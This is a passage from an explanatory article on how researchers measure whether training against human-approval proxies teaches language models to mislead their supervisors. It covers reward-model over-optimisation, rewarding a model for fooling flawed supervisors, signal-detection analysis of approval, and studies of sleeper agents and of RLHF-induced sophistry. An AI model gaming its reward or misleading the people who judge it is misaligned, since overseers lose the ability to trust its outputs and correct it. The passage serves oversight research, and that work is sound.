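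The supervisors judge as they did before, but among 64 answers there is a 47% chance that at least one cites an invented study, and that answer gets the highest score. The false positive rate climbs from 2% to nearly 100%. A little selection helps a lot because it weeds out the plainly wrong answers. After that, more selection mostly favors answers with flaws the supervisors miss.

### Picking the best of N

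Best-of-N sampling is the easiest way to add optimisation pressure. The model stays the same, and the researcher raises the pressure by raising N, the number of outputs sampled. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it at OpenAI as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They drew N summaries of a Reddit post, scored each with a reward model, and kept the top one.

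Researchers measure how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each has become. For best-of-N it has an exact value:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by ranking all the answers the model might give from the lowest score to the highest, with u as an answer's position between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N has a density of N·u^(N−1) at u, so an answer there becomes that many times as likely. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, which gives the formula. Large increases in N produce small increases in KL, which is 1.2 for the best of 8 and only 5.2 for the best of 512.

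Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, a distance measured by KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty that kept each one near its starting point. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with summaries people had written. With light training, the labellers liked the models' summaries more. With heavier training, their preference for the summaries fell even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Summaries from a model at a KL of 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still conveyed the gist of the post. The models trained against the final reward models had KLs of 14 and 18.

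This is over-optimisation, in which measured reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. The labellers who exposed it were unusually good. The researchers had trained them closely after problems with hurried labellers the year before, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The model had exploited the reward model, but competent people could still see that the summaries were bad. Experiments that use human supervisors as stand-ins test for a later failure, in which people approve of the bad summaries too.

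### Why a copy does the judging

Having people supply the reward directly would be simpler, but it nearly always costs too much. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 for every 1,000 comparisons between two answers. Their evaluation used 805 instructions, and in one condition they picked the best of 1,024 answers to each. Finding the best by knockout takes 1,023 comparisons per instruction, so using crowdworkers for this condition alone would have cost around $247,000. Instead, they spent $3,000 on 10,000 comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which could then score any number of answers.

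The drawback of this saving is that the reward model adds its own mistakes to those of its supervisors. AISI's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this generalisation error, and Stiennon and colleagues found an example. They took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, which makes no sense there. The smaller of their two reward models scored the altered summary higher than the original about two thirds of the time, while the larger one did so only a quarter of the time.

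A model trained against a copy of the supervisors' judgement can exploit the copy's errors or the supervisors' own, and the training curve looks the same in both cases. A researcher who sees true quality fall therefore has to ask the supervisors whether they still approve of the outputs. If they don't, the model has learned to exploit the copy's errors, and researchers learn little about human oversight from the experiment. If the supervisors do approve, the model has learned to exploit errors in their judgement.

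The reward model can also hide human weaknesses, because training reinforces only tricks that work on the reward model. A finding that people weren't misled may only mean that the reward model imitated their judgement poorly. Supervisors who notice a trick can't change a reward model that has already been trained unless the researcher collects new judgements and updates it.

An experimenter can avoid using a reward model to imitate the supervisors by having people pick the best of N outputs themselves, if N is small enough. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four. But picking the best of four gives a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.64 nats, which is probably too little optimisation to find a rare way to fool the supervisors.

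### The curve with no people in it

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure the rise and fall precisely, which takes far more judgements than they could buy. They therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its preferences as correct. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

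Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold score followed

d(α − β·d) for best-of-N

d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. For best-of-N the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then turns down. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held. That makes it a real prediction, which is rare in this area.

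Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Making the optimised model larger had surprisingly little effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

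The penalty for straying from the original model didn't help much either. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL from the original model than best-of-N does to reach the same reward, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. The two methods' curves look much more alike when plotted against the reward model's score, and Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had likewise judged the methods about equal at the same average reward.

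For quality to fall rather than level off, the copy has to be wrong in some systematic way about unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind. Random noise alone would only slow the improvement. Suppose the copy's score were the true score plus random noise, with both following a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores would then partly select for answers whose scores the noise had raised. If the noise varied as much as the true score, each extra point of measured reward would bring only half a point of true reward, but true reward would keep rising.

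The gold model's verdicts are correct by definition, so the experiment can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want. The researchers acknowledged this limit and gave the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball. They also doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

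### What has been found since 2025

Recent work confirms the general pattern and shows how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of N up to 8,192. They derived a law for the best gain in true reward that a given amount of feedback can support. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain grows roughly as

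√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is much larger than log M, the extra optimisation has no information to guide it and could make the answers worse.

In the experiments, M ran from 600 to 300,000, and the predicted shape fitted the peak gains closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Under this law, data has sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%. This is moderately good news for a researcher planning a stand-in experiment, because a few thousand human judgements may produce much of the gain that a few hundred thousand would. But Aouad and colleagues didn't use human judgements or train a model on the rewards, and they leave both to future work.

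*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as optimization pressure increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. A researcher has to measure quality at several levels of pressure to find out which occurred, because comparing only the untrained model with the final one doesn't show what happened in between. If the final model is worse, an earlier version may have been much better, in which case stopping earlier would help, or quality may never have improved.

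Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce the decline. One is to combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring answers for best-of-N, notes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles help with errors that differ from model to model. They are likely to help least with the supervisors' own mistakes, which matter most here, because all the models trained on the same supervisors' verdicts will have learned them.

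### Whether simulated labellers have to be noisy

Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, unlike people. Dubois and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training the same kinds of model on three sources of feedback: crowdworkers, a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a group of simulated labellers. To make the simulated labellers inconsistent, they used 13 combinations of language models and prompts and reversed 25% of the verdicts at random.

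GPT-4 gave the wrong picture of training, even though it matched the majority verdict of three people almost as often as another person did (65% versus 66% of the time). With human feedback, the models' win rate against a fixed competitor rose and then fell as they scored higher on the reward model. The erratic group reproduced this pattern. With GPT-4 the win rate did not fall, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that one could safely optimise for much longer. With GPT-4, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning.

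Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. On their measure of inconsistency, people scored 0.35, the erratic group 0.43 and GPT-4 0.1. The decline was strongest with the 13 labellers and the random reversals together, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

This is odd because a model can't exploit a supervisor whose mistakes are purely random. The model is probably exploiting the reward model instead. A reward model trained on a limited number of the supervisor's verdicts learns some of the random mistakes as consistent errors, which can be exploited. With enough comparisons, the mistakes should average out. Aouad and colleagues trained some of their reward models on labels of which a third differed from the gold model's preference, and found the same growth with more data, though the fit was looser.

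AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers had to be noisy to produce over-optimisation, but noise isn't necessary in general. Gao and colleagues got a clear rise and fall with noise-free labels. Their reward models had other reasons to be wrong, such as being smaller than the gold model. It is safer to read AlpacaFarm as evidence that a simulation must match how consistent people are, as well as how often they agree, to show where the decline begins.

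Models also learn poorly from a realistic simulator's feedback. When Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the models, the starting model won 44% of comparisons against the competitor. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55% with human feedback and 50% with GPT-4's, but the model trained on the erratic group's feedback won 43%. GPT-4's more consistent feedback is therefore better for training a good model, while the erratic group's is better for studying how training goes wrong.

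### Rewarding the model for fooling its supervisor

Ordinary training sometimes fails to find a weakness that exists. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that getting models to hack them through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. If a model in a stand-in experiment doesn't mislead its supervisors, that result alone doesn't show whether they are hard to mislead or the training didn't search hard enough.

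One solution is to reward the model for misleading its supervisors. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) did this in a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to six good words and away from four bad ones. The partner is a fixed program that guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before stopping. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, to give the clues.

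The supervisor is also a program. In the basic procedure it finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts how many good words are closer still. Done properly, this gives the exact score, and the researchers then broke it in three ways:

- A lazy supervisor skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes underestimates a clue.
- A negligent supervisor skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overestimates a clue. A weaker version skips only one.
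- A biased supervisor looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, which also leads it to overestimate.

The model's reward was

R = Ro + a(Ro − Rr)

where Ro is the flawed supervisor's score, Rr is the score from a supervisor without the flaw, and a sets the strength of the incentive. When the two supervisors agree, the second term vanishes and the incentive changes nothing. Suppose the flawed supervisor gives two clues a score of 4 each, but one really deserves 4 and the other 2. With a at 0.375, the honest clue earns 4 and the misleading one 4.75. Ordinary training would have had no reason to choose between them.

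With the basic procedure and the weakly negligent supervisor, setting a to 0.375 made the clues much worse, lowering the true score by about 0.65, but the supervisor's score fell by only about 0.05. At that setting, the model benefits overall if the true score falls by more than 3.7 points for each point lost from the supervisor's score, and here it fell by about 13.

The incentive made an existing problem worse. Even without it, the supervisor that skipped two bad words gave the trained model an average of 4.22 when the true score was 2.78. With the incentive at a = 0.75, the true score dropped to 1.73 and the supervisor still gave 4.00. In the runs where the supervisor's flaw mattered, the true score tended to level off without the incentive, but with it rose at first and then declined.

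### Which flaws the oversight aids cover

The researchers compared the basic procedure with two oversight aids. In consultancy, the model lists the good words its clue is meant to suggest, and the supervisor only has to decide whether the partner will guess all of them. In the critiques procedure, a second model also offers critiques, each claiming that the partner will guess a particular bad word before a particular target. The supervisor only has to decide whether any of these claims is right.

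The table gives the true score after training, first without the incentive and then with a at 0.75.

| Supervisor's flaw | Basic procedure | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29, no change | 3.11, no change | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Laziness | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11, no change | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligence | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Bias | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

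Consultancy makes up for a supervisor's laziness, because the supervisor no longer has to go through the good words, but not for negligence, because the supervisor still has to think of the bad words that might get in the way. Critiques also make up for negligence, because the second model brings up the bad words. These successes follow from how the programs work, so they don't show that critiques would help a negligent person. A lazy supervisor under consultancy, for example, does exactly what a flawless one does, which the researchers confirmed by checking that the first training steps were identical.

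Neither aid corrects for a supervisor's bias. Both reduce the searching the supervisor has to do, but the supervisor still makes the final comparison between two words, and a biased supervisor gets it wrong. The researchers compare this to a person reviewing draft legislation. An AI assistant could read the whole draft and predict its effects, but better predictions won't correct the verdict of a reviewer who is attached to certain provisions. Combining people's judgements might help if their biases differ, but if everyone shares a bias, the procedure would have to reward the model for correcting the people who judge it, which seems difficult to arrange.

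The aids also made the flaws they didn't cover harder to exploit. Under consultancy, the weakly negligent supervisor had no visible effect, so the researchers used a more negligent one. With that supervisor, an incentive of 0.75 lowered the true score by only about 0.3 and the supervisor's score by about 0.05. This comparison is rough because supervisors under consultancy score on a different scale, and because the researchers think longer training might have produced a larger effect.

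Greater accuracy from a supervisor isn't always a good sign. With the incentive, the lazy supervisor in the basic procedure scored 66% of clues exactly right, up from 49%, because the true score had fallen towards the supervisor's low estimate. The formula penalises the model whenever the supervisor underrates it, so the model stopped earning points that the supervisor couldn't see.

The researchers also replaced the language model with a best-of-N search that had access to each supervisor's exact score for every clue. With N = 8, the search reached true scores fairly close to the language model's but was more sensitive to the incentive. Against the negligent supervisor in the basic procedure, the search's true score fell from 2.16 to 1.12. A supervisor that resists exploitation by one model may therefore still be exploitable by a better search.

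Rewarding a model for fooling its supervisor uses the reference judgement in training, which an ordinary stand-in experiment must never do. The model in effect receives a hint about where its supervisor is wrong. The result therefore shows how much a model could get away with, but provides little evidence about what it would learn from approval alone, which Wen and colleagues set out to test. If the supervisor still judges well when the model is rewarded for fooling it, that is fairly strong evidence that the supervisor is reliable. If it doesn't, the researcher still has to check whether ordinary training would find the same weakness, and whether the model could have scored well honestly.

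### What simulated supervisors can replace

In artificial sandwiching, a program or a weaker model replaces the non-expert people. A major advantage is that the researcher knows exactly what is wrong with the supervisor. In the CodeNames experiment, the negligent and flawless supervisors differ only in the skipped words, so any difference in their results must come from those words. When a person gives a wrong verdict, the cause might be haste, ignorance or a misread question, and usually nobody can be sure which.

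Simulated supervisors are also cheap enough to repeat an experiment under many conditions, and they can help choose between training methods. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems in simulation and found that the ranking almost matched the one people gave, with a correlation of 0.98. In one exception, people slightly preferred the team's best model trained with reinforcement learning to ChatGPT, while the simulated labellers clearly preferred ChatGPT to that model's simulated counterpart. The instructions were also fairly simple, so the agreement may not extend to tasks that people find hard to judge.

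Simulation can't show which mistakes people make. The CodeNames supervisors were negligent because they were programmed to skip two words, so the experiment isn't evidence that people skip things in the same way or as often. A language model simulating a careless reader will have some human weaknesses, such as the preference for longer answers that Dubois and colleagues found in both crowdworkers and their simulated labellers. But it may also catch errors that a tired person would miss, or be misled by phrasing that wouldn't mislead a person. People may also grow suspicious after being fooled, or bored after a hundred correct answers, while a fixed program doesn't change in these ways.

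It therefore makes sense to use simulated supervisors to debug the training and find roughly where true quality starts to fall, and then use human supervisors for the most important measurements. With best-of-N, this needn't cost much more than studying a fixed model. The researcher can draw and score a thousand answers to each question in advance, then pay people to judge only the highest-scoring answers at, say, N = 1, 16 and 1,000.

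## Measuring whether supervisors were misled

In a hypothetical experiment, supervisors judge 100 outputs from a model before training and 100 after. The model gets 50 right both times, so training hasn't improved its accuracy, but the supervisors' verdicts change.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 40 | 45 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 33 |
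| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 | 17 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 78% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 66% |

The last four rows are the measures Wen and colleagues use. Correctness is the share of outputs that are right according to the reference judgement, and approval is the share that supervisors accept. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs for which the supervisors' judgement differs from the reference judgement, in either direction. The false positive rate, as before, covers only the wrong outputs.

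If training has taught a model to mislead people, approval should rise by more than the gain in correctness can explain, and the supervisors' error rate and false positive rate should rise too. In the example, supervisors accept 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones before training. If they keep judging this way, each additional right output per 100 raises approval by 0.4 points, so a model that improved from 50 right answers to 90 would go from 60% approval to 76%. Correctness doesn't change in the example, so it explains none of the 18-point rise in approval.

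The error rate is the least reliable of these signs. In the example it rises by only 8 points, because supervisors accept 13 more wrong outputs but also reject 5 fewer right ones. If 90 of every 100 outputs were right and supervisors accepted each kind at the same rates as in the table, the error rate would fall from 22% to about 16%, even though the false positive rate would rise from 40% to 66%.

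### Accepting more of everything

After training, the supervisors accept more wrong outputs, but they also accept more right ones. They may have become worse at telling the two apart, or they may be accepting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides one measure of how well the supervisors distinguish right outputs from wrong ones and another of how readily they accept outputs in general.

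The theory assumes that every output gives the supervisor an impression of how good it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs look better than some right ones. The supervisor accepts an output if its impression is above a threshold, called the criterion. In the simplest version, the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

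The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A supervisor who can't tell right from wrong has a d′ of 0. The other number, c, is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the supervisor accepts readily. With H for the share of right outputs accepted and F for the false positive rate, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas as

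d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Before training, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. After training, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.66) is 0.41, so d′ is 0.87 and c is −0.85.

Most of the rise in the false positive rate therefore comes from leniency. The rate would have risen from 40% to 62% if only the criterion (c) had moved, and to 44% if only d′ had fallen. The fall in d′ could easily be chance. With 50 right and 50 wrong outputs per model, the drop of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.41, even if every judgement is independent. The criterion shifted by 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.20.

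The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't separate how well supervisors can tell good work from bad from how readily they approve it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people on a face-recognition test. The first says "old" to 84% of the faces they saw earlier and 16% of the new ones, while the second says "old" to 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they tell old faces from new equally well and the second is more willing to say "old".

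The distinction has changed how researchers interpret results. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after a training course, while c shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12. This suggests that the course didn't just teach them to call everything fake, which was a risk because it showed them 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a reanalysis of earlier experiments on Bad News, an online game meant to help players spot misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical of news in general without making them better at telling true from false.

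The sign of c can differ between studies, so comparisons need to account for it. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign. The sign also flips if a study treats errors as the thing to detect, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does in its proposal for testing how well people check AI-assisted work. Neither difference changes the value of d′.

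### Why the criterion moved

A shift in c doesn't prove that supervisors lowered their standards. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrated this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the tails at its ends point. They simulated observers who called a line long if it seemed to exceed 6 cm. The illusion changed the apparent length of every line by 13%, and the observers never changed their threshold, but the analysis still showed a shift in c and no change in d′. c measures the threshold's position relative to the two curves, so moving both curves together has the same effect on it as moving the threshold.

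Training can move both curves by making a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones look better, for example by teaching it to write more confidently. If supervisors see both models' outputs in random order and don't know which model wrote which, they have little chance to apply a laxer standard to one of them, so a shift in c probably comes from the outputs. In that case, "leniency" means only that supervisors accept more outputs, both right and wrong, as one would expect if the model had learned to impress people.

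Misleading supervisors can do substantial harm even when d′ falls only slightly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. In the example, a simple version of this measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, so the model's reward for being right rather than wrong falls by 40%, while d′ falls by only about 20%. The gap is therefore the better guide to whether human approval is still a useful training signal.

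If a model is right more often than its supervisors, they will usually do better by accepting more of its answers, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice*. In the paper's 10 datasets, people were too strict. When an AI system's advice contradicted their own judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63.

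### Which wrong outputs to compare

The 50 wrong outputs after training may not answer the same questions as the 50 wrong outputs before training. For example, the model might get 40 questions wrong both times, correct 10 of its old mistakes and make 10 new ones.

| Questions | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong both times | 18 (45%) | 24 (60%) |
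| 10 wrong only before | 2 (20%) | none to judge |
| 10 wrong only after | none to judge | 9 (90%) |

Wen and colleagues calculate the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. In the example, this gives a rise of 15 points instead of 26. This comparison is fairer because a change in question difficulty can't explain the result.

But it leaves out the 10 new mistakes, nine of which the supervisors accepted. These may be ordinary errors on questions that are hard to check, or they may be the clearest reward hacking in the experiment, with the model abandoning a right answer for a wrong one that people find more convincing. A researcher should report both figures and read each new mistake.

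Questions that a model gets wrong twice are also probably harder than average for both supervisors and the model, so the 60% is a poor estimate of how often these supervisors would accept wrong answers in general.

Choosing questions by whether the models got them right also distorts approval and the error rate unless the researcher corrects for it. Wen and colleagues drew 100 questions that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They reweighted the judgements to match the full set. If a kind of question makes up 20% of the full set but 40% of the sample, each judgement of it should count half as much.

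### Keeping the judgements comparable

Supervisors shouldn't know which model produced an output, and the two models' outputs should be mixed so that tiredness affects both equally. Wen and colleagues hid the source and never showed anyone the same question twice, since people may judge a question better the second time. Supervisors could still tell the models apart if the trained model has a recognisable style. Asking them at the end to guess which outputs came from the same model would show whether they could.

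Supervisors who learn the right answers as they go can adjust their judgements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently accurate advisers persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21%. Without this feedback, accurate advisers had no advantage, persuading students 38% of the time compared with 48% for inaccurate ones.

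Supervisors might also do worse on the trained model's outputs because they try less hard. To check this, Wen and colleagues recorded how long supervisors spent and, for programs, how many tests they wrote and how varied those tests were. They found no loss of effort. Time was uninformative for the reading questions, because supervisors used the full three minutes for both models. A log of which passages they searched for and opened would have been more useful.

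Excluding careless participants can lower the measured false positive rate, so researchers need to set the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results. Jones and colleagues registered their designs and hypotheses in advance. In their first experiment they excluded 17 of 140 people: 14 for failing an attention check, two for answering in under five seconds on average, and one for consulting outside sources.

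### Paying for honest confidence

A yes-or-no verdict does not show whether a supervisor is certain or guessing. Wen and colleagues asked supervisors to rate their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and tied pay to these ratings when supervisors judged programs. Supervisors earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at 75%. They earned $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence, $2 for a wrong verdict at 75%, and always $2 for "unsure".

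This scheme rewards supervisors for overstating their confidence. A supervisor who thinks a program is 60% likely to be right earns an average of $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Claiming certainty pays best even for a supervisor who has no idea whether the program is right. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they caution against treating stated confidence as a probability.

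Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by stating what they believe. The quadratic rule is a common one. If a supervisor says that an output is right with probability q, the payment might be

$4 × [1 − (o − q)²]

where o is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A supervisor who believes 70% earns $3.16 on average by saying 70%, $2.80 by saying 100% and $3.00 by saying 50%. The differences are small and few people will work them out, so it probably helps to tell supervisors plainly that honesty pays best.

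Graded answers, unlike yes-or-no verdicts, can also test the assumption behind d′ that the two bell curves are equally wide, because each step on the rating scale acts as a separate criterion. Ratings can also be used to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure that doesn't assume bell curves. For the d′ values in the example, this chance would be about 78% before training and 73% after.

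### How many supervisors and outputs

Consider a smaller effect than the one in the example, a false positive rate that rises from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many judgements of wrong outputs for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

If half the outputs are wrong, supervisors must judge 770 per model to provide them.

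The formula assumes that all the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. A trusting supervisor accepts many wrong outputs, and a well-disguised error fools many supervisors. If each supervisor judges m wrong outputs and k supervisors judge each wrong output, n has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρₛ + (k − 1)ρₒ

where ρₛ is the correlation between two judgements by the same supervisor and ρₒ the correlation between two judgements of the same output. The table shows what one model requires if both correlations are 0.1 and different people judge the other model.

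| Wrong outputs per supervisor | Supervisors per wrong output | Judgements | Supervisors | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
| 10 | 1 | 731 | 74 | 731 |
| 10 | 4 | 847 | 85 | 212 |
| 50 | 4 | 2,385 | 48 | 597 |

Extra judgements from the same few supervisors add little information. If ten supervisors each judge 50 wrong outputs, their 500 judgements are only about as informative as 85 independent ones.

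Having the same people judge both models requires far fewer participants, because a trusting person is trusting towards both and the difference cancels out. If training affected everyone's judgement equally, about 35 supervisors would be enough, with each judging 10 different wrong outputs from each model. The real number is higher because the effect varies between people. Jones and colleagues handled such complications by running simulations based on pilot data. They estimated that they needed 120 participants and recruited 140 to allow for exclusions.

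The analysis has to allow for the same dependence. Wen and colleagues compared each supervisor's error rate on the two models, which accounts for differences between people but not for the possibility that several people judged the same question. In one experiment in *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, results that were significant when averaged over the videos participants watched disappeared in a mixed model, which treats the videos as a sample from a larger set. Later experiments with more statistical power did find the effect. When a mixed model can't be fitted, a researcher can use generalised estimating equations, as in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*. A researcher can also resample whole groups of related items instead of single judgements, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does in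 testing whether language models recognise AI-written text.

Pooling everyone's verdicts can also distort d′. If a strict supervisor and a lenient one both have a d′ of 2.0, with criteria at +1 and −1, their combined verdicts give a d′ of only 1.28. Calculating d′ for each person avoids this, but someone who sees only five wrong outputs may well accept all of them, and z(1) is infinite. The most common remedy changes only rates of 0 and 1, moving each by half an output, so 5 out of 5 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Another adjusts every supervisor's rates by adding 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number judged, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the second may work better.

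### Persuasive errors and hidden errors

Supervisors may accept a wrong output because a good argument convinced them or because they couldn't find the flaw. Wen and colleagues describe both better-argued wrong answers to reading questions and faulty programs that passed the supervisors' own tests.

In the example, supervisors accept 90% of the right outputs after training, up from 80%, which suggests that something made the outputs more convincing in general. If training had only hidden the flaws in wrong outputs, supervisors would still accept 80% of the right ones and, with a false positive rate of 66%, d′ would have dropped to 0.43 instead of 0.87. Researchers who study lying make a similar distinction. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* measures how credible a speaker seems regardless of the truth, and separately how easily listeners can tell that speaker's lies from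 truths.

This clue isn't conclusive, because some kinds of persuasion help only wrong outputs. A model with a right answer can quote real evidence, so learning to invent quotations mostly helps it when it is wrong. Learning to do this would produce the same numbers as learning to hide its flaws.

Researchers can isolate persuasion by showing some supervisors only the answer and others the answer with its argument. Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison and found conversations with an AI adviser substantially more persuasive than a one-line statement of the adviser's answer. They also assigned advisers to argue for true or false answers, which separates the ability to persuade from the advantage of being right. Being right made advisers more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and it didn't make the one-line statements any more persuasive.

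It also helps to ask supervisors how likely an answer is to be correct before and after they see the argument for it, as Recchia and colleagues did with participants who talked with a model. A supervisor whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 50% to 90% has been persuaded, whereas one who starts at 75% because they know the model is usually right, and stays there after looking for mistakes, probably didn't find any.

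The most direct test is to mark the flaw, such as a faulty line or an invented quotation, and ask a new group of supervisors to judge the output. Correct outputs need marks in equally suspicious places so that the marks don't give the answer away. If the new group rejects most of the wrong outputs that the first group accepted, the flaws were hard to find. If it still accepts them, people either found the argument convincing or lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw. Comparing verdicts with and without the argument would show which.

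## A complete experiment, step by step

In September 2024, Wen and colleagues posted *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they presented the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained language models on imitations of human approval, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Other researchers often cite the result as an example of training that accidentally produced misleading behaviour. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that the training code cut most of the stories short, and that they couldn't reproduce the reward hacking in the one setting where they fixed this.

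### Misleading by accident

Wen and colleagues expected a reward model to inherit people's weakness for rhetoric, so a language model trained against it might learn to fool both the reward model and people. They call this "U-Sophistry" (unintended). In "I-Sophistry" (intended), researchers build in the misleading behaviour.

In most earlier work on misleading models, researchers caused the misleading behavior on purpose. In the part of their study that used human judges, Sharma and colleagues (2023) told a model to deceive people. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", which write insecure code when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rewards they had designed to be easy to hack. Researchers also had many examples of unintended reward hacking, but these rarely fooled anyone. For example, a boat in a video game gets a high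 score by going in circles and hitting the same target, but anyone watching can see what it is doing.

Sceptics could therefore argue that models mislead people only when someone deliberately sets them up to do it. To answer this objection, Wen and colleagues needed a reward, training examples and prompts that a developer might have used without trying to make the model mislead people.

### The tasks and the starting models

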